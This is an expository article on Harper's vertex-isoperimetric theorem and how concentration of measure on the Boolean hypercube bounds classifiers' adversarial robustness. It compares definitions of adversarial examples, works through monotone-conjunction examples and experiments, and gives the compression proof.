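# Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem and adversarial bit flips on the Boolean hypercube

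## What are the Boolean hypercube, bit flips and the error region?

Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem is a result in combinatorics about sets of binary strings. Any set of n-bit strings can be enlarged by adding every string that differs from some member in at most a given number of bits. In 1966 L. H. Harper worked out which sets of a given size grow least when enlarged this way. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) applied the theorem to classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, they took the set to be the inputs that a classifier labels wrongly. They proved that if every string is equally likely and the classifier is wrong on a fixed share of them (say 1%), an attacker who changes a small fraction of the bits can turn most inputs into mistakes.

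An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, after the classifier has been trained, to cause a mistake. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would alter a neural network's label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Optimised changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero.

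### Strings, distances and errors

In the theorem, an input is a string of n bits. Each bit can represent the answer to a yes/no question about an object, such as whether a program calls a certain system function or whether an email contains the word "invoice". The set of all 2^n such strings is the Boolean hypercube, written {0,1}^n. When n = 3, the eight strings are the corners of an ordinary cube, and two corners share an edge when their strings differ in one bit. Flipping a bit moves along one edge. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, which is also the smallest number of flips that turns one into the other. For example, 10110 and 11100 differ in the second and fourth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2.

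Under the uniform distribution, every string has probability 2^−n, as if each bit were set by an independent fair coin toss. Real features rarely follow this distribution. In emails, for example, some words tend to appear together, and most words are absent from most emails. Diochnos and colleagues chose the uniform distribution because it is natural and because many problems in learning theory already use it. They acknowledged that their bounds do not cover the distributions of images or voices.

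Two functions act on the strings. The ground truth c gives the correct label of every string, and the classifier h gives the label that the trained program outputs. The error region is the set of strings on which they disagree, {x : h(x) ≠ c(x)}. Its probability μ is the initial error, the chance that the classifier mislabels a random input before anyone tampers with it. The attacker receives a random input x and has a budget r, the largest number of bits they may flip. The attack succeeds if some string within r flips of x lies in the error region. (Other researchers compare the classifier's new output with its old one, or with the correct label of the original input, and these tests can give quite different answers.)

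The r-neighbourhood of a set A of strings consists of all strings within Hamming distance r of some member of A, including A itself. An input is vulnerable to an attacker who can flip up to r bits exactly when it lies in the r-neighbourhood of the error region, so the share of vulnerable inputs is the probability of that neighbourhood.

For example, suppose that a filter should flag a message when features 1 and 2 are both present, but the trained filter also requires feature 3. The two rules disagree only on strings that begin 110, so μ = 1/8. One flip reaches such a string from any string that begins 010, 100 or 111, so half of all inputs are within one flip of the error region, including those already in it. Two flips raise the share to 7/8, and three cover every input. The remaining n − 3 bits make no difference, so three flips are enough however long the strings are.

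A defender wants an error region of the same probability that lies much further from the other inputs. The geometry of the cube determines whether such a region can exist.

### How the cube differs from a low-dimensional space

Each bit of a uniformly random n-bit string has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. The bits are independent, so their variances add, and the number of ones in the string has mean n/2, variance n/4 and standard deviation √n/2. This number follows a binomial distribution, which is close to normal for large n, so about 99.7% of strings have a number of ones within three standard deviations of the mean.

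| Number of bits n | Mean number of ones | Standard deviation | Range within three standard deviations | Width of the range as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 35 to 65 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15.8 | 453 to 547 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 4,850 to 5,150 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 498,500 to 501,500 | 0.3% |

The spread in the number of ones grows with the square root of n, while the range of possible counts grows with n. A string of 10,000 bits can have anywhere from 0 to 10,000 ones, and the all-zeros string is 10,000 flips away from the all-ones string. But nearly all strings have between 4,850 and 5,150 ones, because there are far more strings with counts near the middle. Only one string has no ones, while the strings with exactly 5,000 ones make up about 0.8% of the cube.

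Now let the error region be the set of strings with at most 4,883 ones, which has a probability of about 1% by the normal approximation. A string with 5,000 ones is 117 flips away from this region, since the attacker must turn 117 ones into zeros. About 99% of all strings have at most 5,116 ones, and the attacker can move any of these into the region with at most 233 flips. The region's 233-neighbourhood therefore contains about 99% of the cube, even though two strings can be up to 10,000 flips apart.

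This does not happen on a line. If a point falls at random on a track 10,000 metres long, it has a 1% probability of landing in the first 100 metres. Extending that stretch by 233 metres raises the probability to 3.3%.

Two random strings disagree at each position with probability 1/2, so with 10,000 bits they typically differ in about 5,000 places. Any given string in the error region is therefore thousands of flips from a typical input. The region as a whole is still close to most inputs, because 1% of 2^10,000 is an enormous number of strings, and at least one of them almost always matches the input in nearly every position.

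An error region made up of the strings with few ones is rather favourable to the defender. If the errors were instead scattered at random over 1% of the cube, a single flip would practically always be enough to reach one. Every string has 10,000 neighbours at distance 1, and the chance that none of them is in the error region is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. If the classifier were wrong on exactly the strings that begin with seven zeros, a little under 1% of the total, seven flips would be enough from any string.

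The strings with at most k ones form the Hamming ball of radius k around the all-zeros string. By Harper's theorem, no set of the same size grows more slowly than a Hamming ball. This leads to the claim that a classifier whose error probability stays constant as n grows is vulnerable, on most uniformly random inputs, to an attacker who flips on the order of √n bits.

The claim does not apply to a classifier that agrees with the ground truth on every string, because its error region is empty. The claim is only that a mislabelled string exists nearby, so it does not by itself give a way to find which bits to flip.

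### Spheres, Gaussians and the continuous cube

Early explanations of adversarial examples looked for a fault in the networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the main cause was that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. In 2018 several groups considered whether the geometry of the input space might be enough to produce adversarial examples, whatever the classifier. They worked in different spaces and under different conditions, but all found vulnerability to changes of about 1/√n of the extent of the space. On the Boolean hypercube, this is about √n flips out of n bits.

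Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million new random points. A search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if a classifier errs on a constant share of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n. The geometry matches that of the hypercube, with latitude in place of the number of ones. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so even a cap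 around the pole that holds 1% of the surface must extend almost to the equator.

It is less clear whether this carries over to natural data. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. So on MNIST, geometry alone does not force errors to be as close as the network's are, and a better classifier could in principle be much more robust at the same accuracy.

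In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that a smooth function turns a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers into an image. Let L be the largest factor by which this function stretches distances. If no class takes up more than half of the probability, a change of size 2L is enough to alter the label of more than 80% of images. A typical image, after rescaling, has a size of at least √(d−1), so the change is tiny by comparison when L is small and d is large. The bound counts any change of label, so it applies even to a perfect classifier, whose label should change when the true class does. They concluded that either small changes to images can fool people too, or no smooth function of many Gaussian variables can describe natural images.

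Images whose pixel values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 are points in the continuous unit cube [0,1]^n. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) analyses this cube with a related isoperimetric inequality. One of its measures of change is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels, which equals the Hamming distance on strings of zeros and ones. Suppose a class is spread evenly over the cube and a classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class. The paper's bound then implies that at least 99.97% of the class is either already mislabelled or within distance √n, by this measure, of a point with a different label.

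The guarantee weakens as the data become more concentrated, because the bound multiplies the failure probability by the class's maximum density. If the class occupies only the corner of the cube where every pixel is below 1/2, that density is 2^n and the bound is useless. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the data distribution, more than the dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, who had worked on the Boolean hypercube, also found a common argument behind these results. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) relies on concentration of measure, the property that nearly all of a space lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. On the hypercube, the first of the argument's two steps is to choose a number of flips b large enough that the b-neighbourhood of any set with probability at least 1/2 has probability greater than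 1 − μ.

1. The b-neighbourhood of the error region must have probability at least 1/2. If it had less, the strings outside it would make up more than half the cube, and their own b-neighbourhood would have probability greater than 1 − μ. That is too large to miss the error region, so some string outside the b-neighbourhood of the error region would lie within b flips of an error, which is a contradiction.
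2. Since the b-neighbourhood of the error region has probability at least 1/2, another b flips extend it to more than 1 − μ of the cube.

If the initial error is 1%, an attacker with a budget of 2b can therefore reach a mistake from more than 99% of inputs. On the hypercube, b is of order √n. The argument doesn't require knowing which sets grow slowest, and it works equally well for spheres, Gaussian distributions and many other spaces. However, its constants are worse than those from an exact isoperimetric inequality, as Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledged. Harper's theorem is such an inequality for the Boolean hypercube, so it can give a specific number of flips there as well as a rate of growth.

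In other theoretical work, the network is random and the input is fixed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) considers a convolutional network with random weights and an input with d coordinates, most of them not close to zero. With probability at least 0.95, one step of gradient descent with a length of order 1/√d times that of the input flips the network's yes/no output. The ratio is the familiar one, but the proof is for untrained networks.

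## When does a perturbed input count as an adversarial example?

A perturbed input x' counts as an adversarial example if the classifier's label for it, h(x'), differs from a reference label. The reference can be c(x'), the correct label of x'; h(x), the classifier's label for the original input x; or c(x), the correct label of x. By 2018 researchers had used all three, and Diochnos and colleagues sorted them into a taxonomy before proving their bounds. Their theorem about √n flips uses c(x'). The other two can make the same classifier look several times more robust, or make a perfect classifier look fragile.

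### Definitions and formulas

Under the error-region definition, x' is an adversarial example if h(x') ≠ c(x'), meaning the classifier mislabels the string it receives. Gilmer and colleagues used this definition implicitly for points on spheres. The prediction-change definition requires h(x') ≠ h(x), regardless of the ground truth. Szegedy and colleagues used it for images, as did Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi. The corrupted-instance definition requires h(x') ≠ c(x), where x' is seen as a damaged copy of x and the classifier should recover the original's label.

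Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a stricter test that requires both h(x') ≠ c(x') and h(x') ≠ c(x). With only two labels, both can hold only if c(x') = c(x), so the flips must preserve the correct label and the classifier must mislabel x'. Suggala and colleagues also exclude inputs that the classifier mislabels before the attack, and treat those as ordinary errors.

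Each definition gives two measures. The risk at budget r is the probability that a random input has an adversarial example within r flips, and the robustness is the average number of flips needed to reach one. In the formulas, d(x, x') is the Hamming distance, ∃ means "there exists", and Pr and E are the probability and the average over a random input x.

| Definition | Risk at budget r | Robustness |
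|---|---|---|
| Error region | Pr[∃x': d(x, x') ≤ r and h(x') ≠ c(x')] | E[min{d(x, x') : h(x') ≠ c(x')}] |
| Prediction change | Pr[∃x': d(x, x') ≤ r and h(x') ≠ h(x)] | E[min{d(x, x') : h(x') ≠ h(x)}] |
| Corrupted instance | Pr[∃x': d(x, x') ≤ r and h(x') ≠ c(x)] | E[min{d(x, x') : h(x') ≠ c(x)}] |
| Strict | Pr[∃x': d(x, x') ≤ r, h(x') ≠ c(x') and h(x') ≠ c(x)] | E[min{d(x, x') : h(x') ≠ c(x') and h(x') ≠ c(x)}] |

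The probability that r flips are not enough is 1 minus the risk at budget r. On the hypercube, the robustness is the sum of these probabilities over r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For the earlier message filter, which should require only features 1 and 2 but also requires feature 3, the error-region robustness is 7/8 + 1/2 + 1/8 = 1.5 flips.

The four definitions pick out different messages as vulnerable to an attacker with one flip:

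| Definition | First three bits of the vulnerable inputs | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | 010, 100, 110, 111 | 1/2 |
| Prediction change | 011, 101, 110, 111 | 1/2 |
| Corrupted instance | 011, 101, 110, 111 | 1/2 |
| Strict | 110, 111 | 1/4 |

Adding feature 1 to a message that begins 010 gives 110, which the filter should flag but doesn't. The filter's output hasn't changed, so only the error-region definition counts this as an attack. Adding feature 2 to a message that begins 101 gives 111, which the filter correctly flags. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count this as an attack, although the filter was right before and after the change. Adding feature 3 to a message that begins 110 corrects the filter's mistake, and the prediction-change definition counts that as an attack too.

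### When the definitions agree

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree on any input x that the classifier labels correctly, because h(x) = c(x). The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree on any input whose correct label stays the same under every perturbation within the budget, because c(x') = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this second condition truth proximity. All three definitions agree on inputs that meet both conditions.

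Good image classifiers come close to meeting both conditions when pixel changes are tiny, because the classifier is usually right and a person still sees the same object. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (June 2026) still used the error-region, prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, and judged them nearly equivalent in practice for this reason.

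On the uniform hypercube, truth proximity fails for at least some inputs unless c gives every string the same label. Flipping one bit at a time can turn a string with label 0 into a string with label 1, and the correct label has to change at some step. If both labels have constant probability, truth proximity fails for nearly every input at a budget of order √n, because concentration of measure puts nearly every string within that many flips of a string with the other correct label. An attacker with the budget in the √n theorem can therefore usually change the correct answer as well as find a mistake, so the mislabelled string near an input may have a different correct label from the input itself.

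The √n limit does not apply under the strict definition. Suppose the correct label c is the first bit, and the classifier h outputs 1 exactly when the first two bits are both 1. They disagree on strings that begin 10, so the initial error is 1/4, and at most two flips reach the error region from any input. If an input begins with 0, its correct label is 0, so a strict adversarial example would need a correct label of 0 and a classifier label of 1. No such string exists, because h outputs 1 only when the first bit is 1. Half of all inputs are therefore safe in the strict sense against any number of flips, however long the strings are.

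### A perfect classifier

A classifier that agrees with c on every string has zero error-region risk at every budget and, by convention, infinite robustness. For this classifier, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are identical, and both count every perturbation that changes the correct label as a failure.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, gave parity functions as an extreme case. A parity function reports whether the number of ones in certain chosen positions is odd, so flipping any one of those positions changes the correct label. With a budget of one flip, a perfect classifier for parity therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 1. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, compared the perfect classifier with one that always outputs 0. Under the uniform distribution, the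 constant classifier is wrong on half of the inputs, but its corrupted-instance risk is only 1/2 because flips never change its output.

The same thing happens with simpler rules. Suppose the ground truth outputs 1 exactly when k particular bits all equal 1. With one flip, the perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of (k+1)/2^k, because the attacker can change the correct label of any string in which all k bits are 1 or exactly one of them is 0. The classifier that always outputs 0 has a risk of 1/2^k, because it errs only when all k bits are 1. For example, if a message should be flagged when features 1 and 2 are both present, the exact rule has a risk of 3/4 and a filter that never flags anything has a risk of 1/4. As the budget approaches n, a constant classifier has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the ground truth always has the lowest error-region risk.

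Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has zero risk because it errs on no string. Diochnos and colleagues regard this as the right answer, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it as a restriction, because the definition then makes sense only for imperfect classifiers. Claims that even a perfect classifier must have adversarial examples, such as the one Shafahi and colleagues proved on the continuous cube, need a definition based on changes of label.

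### Monotone conjunctions

A monotone conjunction, such as the message filter, is a rule that outputs 1 exactly when every variable on a fixed list equals 1. Diochnos and colleagues used these rules to measure how much the definitions can differ, because the distances can be calculated by hand.

Let c and h be monotone conjunctions with |c| and |h| variables. Of these variables, m are mutual (in both c and h), u are undiscovered (only in c), and w are wrong (only in h). So |c| = m + u and |h| = m + w.

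The two rules disagree when all the mutual variables equal 1 and exactly one of the other two groups consists entirely of ones. Counting these strings gives the initial error:

μ = (2^w + 2^u − 2) · 2^(−m−u−w)

For the filter, m = 2, u = 0 and w = 1, so μ = (2 + 1 − 2)/8 = 1/8, as before.

The prediction-change robustness is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|). If j of the variables on the list of h equal 0, the attacker has to flip all j of them to change the output to 1, and j is |h|/2 on average. The second term comes from the case where none of them equal 0, which has probability 2^(−|h|). The output is then already 1, and a single flip changes it to 0. The corrupted-instance robustness also grows with |h|, and lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2.

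If h ≠ c, the error-region robustness is at least min(|h|, |c|)/16 and at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|), so it depends on the length of the shorter of the two lists. For the upper bound, the attacker turns on every variable on the shorter list. If every variable on the longer list is then also on, the attacker turns off one that appears only there. The shorter rule now outputs 1 and the longer one outputs 0, so h is wrong because c is correct by definition.

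Suppose that there are 100 variables, that c uses 20 of them and that h uses all 100. Then m = 20, u = 0 and w = 80, and the initial error is about 2^−20, or one in a million. The definitions give very different pictures of this classifier:

| Definition | Risk with no flips | Risk with 10 flips | Average flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | about 1 in a million | 59% | about 10 |
| Prediction change | 0 | about 1.5 in 10^17 | about 50 |
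| Corrupted instance | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million | about 50 |
| Strict | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million | infinite |

A random string has about 10 zeros among the 20 variables of c. An attacker who changes them to ones changes the correct label from 0 to 1, but the classifier still outputs 0 because about 40 of the other 80 variables are 0. To make the classifier output 1, the attacker has to change all of the roughly 50 zeros to ones, which also makes the correct label 1, so the new output is right.

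This classifier is correct on all but one in a million inputs, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions give almost the same average number of flips. The error-region figure differs from these by a factor of five entirely because truth proximity fails. High accuracy is therefore not enough to make the definitions interchangeable, and the argument that they are nearly equivalent for images depends on small changes not altering the correct label.

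The strict risk stays at one in a million because h outputs 1 only on strings where c also outputs 1. If the correct label is 0, the attacker can't make h output 1 without also changing the correct label. In this example, every attack that raises the error-region risk to 59% changes the correct label.

Attackers can carry out such an attack without inside knowledge. If they can submit strings to a monotone conjunction and see its output, they can find every variable on its list with n queries. For each position i, they submit the string with a zero at i and ones everywhere else, and the output is 0 exactly when variable i is on the list.

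### Experiments with two learning algorithms

In the example, h has a much longer list than c, and a real learning algorithm might not produce such a classifier. Diochnos and colleagues tested two algorithms on strings of n = 100 uniformly random bits, with a target error of ε = 0.01 and a permitted failure probability of δ = 0.05. They tried 30 lengths for the list of c, from 1 to 100, and averaged over 500 runs for each length. Every run used a new random target, and they estimated the robustness of the learned classifier on 10,000 new random strings.

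FIND-S, a standard textbook algorithm, starts with a list of all 100 variables. For each training example with the correct label 1, it removes every variable that equals 0, since that variable can't be on the true list. It ignores examples with label 0. There are 2^100 − 1 possible conjunctions, and a standard formula, (1/ε) · ln((2^100 − 1)/δ) rounded up, gives 7,232 training examples as enough for the desired accuracy.

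The outcome depends on how often label 1 occurs, which is once in every 2^|c| strings on average. If c has 8 variables, about 28 of the 7,232 examples have label 1. Each removes about half of the remaining wrong variables, so the algorithm finds the exact rule. The measured error was zero for every target of up to 8 variables, and the error-region robustness was infinite. If c has 20 variables, the expected number of examples with label 1 is 0.007, so the algorithm almost always finishes with the 100 variables it started with.

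The prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness of these classifiers was therefore about 50 for all targets of 20 or more variables. The error-region robustness was about |c|/2, so the gap was widest for the shorter targets in this range and had almost closed at 99 variables. The average error was below 0.0001 for all targets of 14 to 99 variables, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. The prediction-change definition also ranks some classifiers oddly, giving a robustness of about 4 to the perfect classifier for an 8-variable target and about 50 to a classifier that has learned nothing about a 20-variable target.

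The Swapping Algorithm comes from Leslie Valiant's work on evolvability, which models evolution as a form of learning. It keeps one candidate rule at a time and tries small variations that add a variable, drop one or exchange one for another. It estimates each variation's accuracy on random samples and moves to one that is clearly better or, if there is none, to one that is about as good. The algorithm needs at most ⌈log2(3/(2ε))⌉ variables to reach a target error of ε, or 8 variables for ε = 0.01. At that setting, it finds targets of up to 8 variables exactly, and for longer targets it settles on an 8-variable rule with an error of at most 1%.

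The definitions gave almost the same results for its classifiers. Each classifier h lists no more variables than the target c, so min(|h|, |c|) = |h|, and all three measures depend on the same number. For targets of 20 to 99 variables, all three are about 4 flips. They differ slightly for targets of 9 to 19 variables. For example, if h has 8 of the 9 variables of c, the missing variable equals 1 in half of all strings. In those strings the attacker needs an extra flip to make the two rules disagree, which raises the error-region average from 4 to 4.5.

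On a 20-variable target, the classifier from FIND-S scores higher than the one from the Swapping Algorithm on both measures, but the ratio is 50 to 4 under prediction change and about 10 to 4 under the error-region definition. These experiments show that the choice of definition can change the result by a large factor, but they cover only one family of very simple rules and one distribution, so they don't give the size of the effect for other classifiers.

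### Which definition to use

The prediction-change definition is the easiest to apply, because it requires only the classifier, not the true labels. But a classifier that gives every string the same output is perfectly robust under this definition, however often that output is wrong.

The corrupted-instance definition requires the correct label of the original input, which any labelled test set supplies. It also works when labels are noisy and no function labels every input correctly. Gourdeau describes it as the most widely used definition, and it is still common in theoretical work. For example, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives a classifier a penalty of 1 whenever an attacker can move a point into the opposite class.

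Suggala and colleagues argued that this definition creates a false conflict between accuracy and robustness. If two nearby inputs have different correct labels, an accurate classifier has to change its output between them, and the definition penalises it for doing so. They considered classifiers that minimise the ordinary error plus any multiple of the adversarial risk. With the strict definition, and with correctness judged against the best possible classifier, every such minimiser also has the lowest possible ordinary error. With a corrupted-instance version, they could prove this only when inputs with a differently labelled point within the attacker's reach have probability zero, and they showed that the result can fail otherwise. On the uniform hypercube, this condition fails for every ground truth that uses both labels, even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

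Photographs can present the same difficulty if the permitted changes are large. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, give the example of a photograph of a rose hip. Some noise or blur leaves it recognisable, but a different change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else. A classifier that keeps the label "rose hip" for all changes of that size must be wrong about the second picture. They point out that the usual measure of robust accuracy, one minus the corrupted-instance risk, measures stability rather than correctness. They propose measuring a change by how far it moves the image towards training images with other labels, so heavy noise can count as a small change. This estimates where the correct label changes without anyone labelling the altered image.

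The main argument for the error-region definition is that it counts only inputs that the classifier mislabels. Gourdeau and colleagues preferred it because they wanted the adversary's power to come from making the classifier and the ground truth differ. They call it the "exact in the ball" definition, since a robust classifier has to match c exactly on the Hamming ball of radius r around the input. They call the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball", since h has to output the single label c(x) throughout the ball. Some later papers use only these newer names.

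An obvious objection to the error-region condition is that checking it requires knowing c(x'), and a data set usually doesn't include the correct labels of the strings an attacker might create. Diochnos and colleagues replied that defining risk is separate from computing or approximating it. The other definitions can serve as approximations when c(x') is unknown.

This reply is convincing for theorems about the hypercube, because the proof that a mislabelled string exists within r flips uses only the size of the error region and doesn't require evaluating c on any particular string. It is less helpful for measuring the robustness of an actual classifier. Gourdeau and colleagues noted that a learner could evaluate the risk on the hypercube with membership queries, which return the correct label of any string the learner chooses. This can fail when people have to supply the labels. Gourdeau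 recounts that when Baum and Lang tried it with handwritten characters in 1992, the images their algorithm generated often looked meaningless to the people labelling them. Her thesis considers more limited queries, including one kind that returns labels only for points near the training examples. Another kind reports whether h and c agree everywhere in a region around a training example, and gives a counterexample if they don't.

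Researchers still have no standard definition. Pydi and Jog wrote in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) that this lack of agreement made results hard to compare. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues chose a definition based on the data. They used the error-region definition because their problems placed a lot of probability near the boundary between labels, where a small change can alter the correct answer. Requiring a constant label around each image is reasonable for CIFAR-10, which has well-separated classes such as boats and dogs. Gourdeau uses MNIST as an example where this assumption may fail, because a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

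Which definition fits better also depends on the attacker's aim. Someone trying to get spam past a filter needs the altered message to remain spam, so the strict definition describes their problem better. The √n theorem guarantees that the filter mislabels some nearby message, but it could be a harmless message that the filter wrongly blocks.

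## What does Harper's theorem say, and why is it true?

The inputs vulnerable to r flips are the r-neighbourhood of the error region. A lower bound on the size of this neighbourhood that depends only on the number of strings in the region therefore applies to every classifier. Harper's theorem gives the best possible bound of this kind, because for each number of strings it identifies a set of that size with the smallest possible r-neighbourhood.

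### Balls and faces

Let |A| be the number of strings in a set A, and let N(A) be its 1-neighbourhood, which consists of A and every string one flip away. Sets of the same size can have neighbourhoods of different sizes. For example, the four 3-bit strings that begin with 0 form a face of the cube, and flipping the first bit reaches the other four, so the face's neighbourhood contains all 8 strings. The ball {000, 100, 010, 001} also has four strings, but its neighbourhood contains only 7, because 111 is two flips from the nearest string in the ball. This comparison comes from the combinatorics lecture notes *Isoperimetric inequalities*.

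The gap is much wider for long strings. Half of all 10,001-bit strings begin with 0, and every other string is one flip away from this half. The strings with at most 5,000 ones also make up half of the cube, but one flip adds only the strings with exactly 5,001 ones, about 0.8% of the cube. Allowing up to 100 flips expands this ball to about 97.7% of the cube.

The face has fewer edges leading out of it than the ball does. In the 3-cube, four edges leave the face and six leave the ball, but the face's edges lead to four different strings and the ball's to only three. Harper's 1964 theorem is about edges, and it shows that subcubes such as the face minimize the number of outgoing edges when the size is a power of two. His 1966 vertex theorem is the relevant one for attacks because it concerns the number of inputs from which an attacker can reach the region, regardless of how many ways there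 are to reach it from each input.

### The simplicial order

Complete balls come in only a few sizes. With 3 bits, a ball has 1, 4, 7 or 8 strings. To build a good set of any other size, Harper's theorem lists all the strings in a fixed order, called the simplicial order. Strings with fewer ones come first. If two strings have the same number of ones, the one with a 1 at the first position where they differ comes first. An initial segment is the set of the first m strings in this order, for some m.

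| Size m | String added | Size of the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 6 |
| 3 | 010 | 7 |
| 4 | 001 | 7 |
| 5 | 110 | 8 |
| 6 | 101 | 8 |
| 7 | 011 | 8 |
| 8 | 111 | 8 |

Harper's theorem is that no set A of n-bit strings has a smaller neighbourhood than the initial segment I of the same size, that is, |N(A)| ≥ |N(I)|. For 3 bits, the right-hand column therefore gives the smallest possible neighbourhood size for each set size.

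An initial segment is a ball around the all-zeros string, with part of the next layer filled in if the size requires it. A layer is the set of strings with a given number of ones. The choice of strings within the partial layer matters. For example, a set of eight 4-bit strings can contain the five strings with at most one 1 and three of the six strings with two. The simplicial order chooses 1100, 1010 and 1001, which all begin with 1. Changing a 0 to a 1 in any of these gives 1110, 1101 or 1011, so the set and its neighbors total 14 strings. If 0110 replaces 1001, 0111 also becomes a neighbor, and the total is 15. The Kruskal–Katona theorem, an earlier result, gives the general rule for choosing strings within a single layer.

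The theorem extends from one flip to any number because the neighbourhood of an initial segment is itself an initial segment. Suppose the last, partly filled layer of an initial segment has k ones. One flip completes that layer and reaches some strings with k+1 ones. Turning off the last 1 of a string with k+1 ones gives the earliest string that can be reached by turning off any of its 1s, so the string is in the neighbourhood exactly when turning off its last 1 gives a member of the segment. Moving to an earlier string with k+1 ones and turning off its last 1 gives either the same string as before or an earlier one, so the strings reached are the earliest in their layer. Harper's theorem then applies again at each flip, as Räty (2018) notes in *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem*, and initial segments have the smallest r-neighbourhoods for every r.

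### The proof by compression

*The Kruskal–Katona theorem*, from the same lecture notes, sets out a plan that most combinatorial proofs of this kind follow. Such a proof chooses an order, defines operations that push a set towards the start of that order without enlarging its neighbourhood, and then shows that only initial segments are unchanged by every operation. For Harper's theorem, one exceptional set is also unchanged, and the proof has to deal with it.

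The proof is by induction on the number of bits. With one bit, the theorem is obvious. Suppose it holds for strings of n−1 bits, and let A be a set of n-bit strings.

1. Choose a position i. Let A₀ be the set of strings in A with a 0 at position i, and A₁ the set of those with a 1 there, with bit i deleted from every string. Both are now sets of (n−1)-bit strings.
2. Count the neighbourhood in two halves. A string with a 0 at position i belongs to N(A) if its other bits are in N(A₀), or if flipping bit i leads into A, which happens when its other bits are in A₁. The same reasoning applies to strings with a 1 at position i. So |N(A)| = |N(A₀) ∪ A₁| + |N(A₁) ∪ A₀|.
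3. Replace A₀ and A₁ with initial segments B₀ and B₁ of the same sizes, and put bit i back. This operation is called a compression, and it gives a set B with |B| = |A|.
4. Compare the neighbourhoods. B₀, B₁ and their neighbourhoods are all initial segments, so one part of each union contains the other, and the size of the union is the larger of the two sizes. By the theorem for n−1 bits, |N(B₀)| ≤ |N(A₀)| and |N(B₁)| ≤ |N(A₁)|. Therefore

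|N(B)| = max(|N(B₀)|, |B₁|) + max(|N(B₁)|, |B₀|) ≤ max(|N(A₀)|, |A₁|) + max(|N(A₁)|, |A₀|) ≤ |N(A)|.

Each compression that changes the set moves strings earlier in the simplicial order, so the process must stop. The set is then compressed, meaning that compressing it at any position leaves it unchanged.

For example, let A be the four 3-bit strings with an even number of ones: 000, 110, 101 and 011. Every other string is one flip from A, so N(A) has 8 strings. Splitting on the third bit gives A₀ = {00, 11} and A₁ = {10, 01}. The order for two bits is 00, 10, 01, 11, so compression replaces both sets with the first two strings, {00, 10}, which gives 000, 100, 001 and 101. Compressing at the first bit then gives 000, 010, 100 and 110. No further compression changes this set, which is a face of the cube and not an initial segment. Its neighborhood still has all 8 strings.

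Suppose B is compressed but isn't an initial segment. Then some string x is missing from B although a later string y is in it. If x and y had the same bit at some position i, they would be in the same half of the cube when it is split at i. Because B is compressed, its part of that half is an initial segment, so it would contain x as well as y. Therefore x and y differ at every position, which makes them complements.

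This applies to every such pair, so there can be only one. No string lies between x and y, because a member of B there would have to be the complement of x, which is y, and a missing string there would have to be the complement of y, which is x. So y comes immediately after x. Taking complements reverses the simplicial order, so the only string whose complement comes immediately after it is the last one in the first half of the list. There is therefore just one exceptional set for each n, the first half of the list with its last string replaced by the next one. For n = 3 it is the face in the example, with 110 in place of 001. For n = 4 it is the set above that grows to 15 strings instead of 14.

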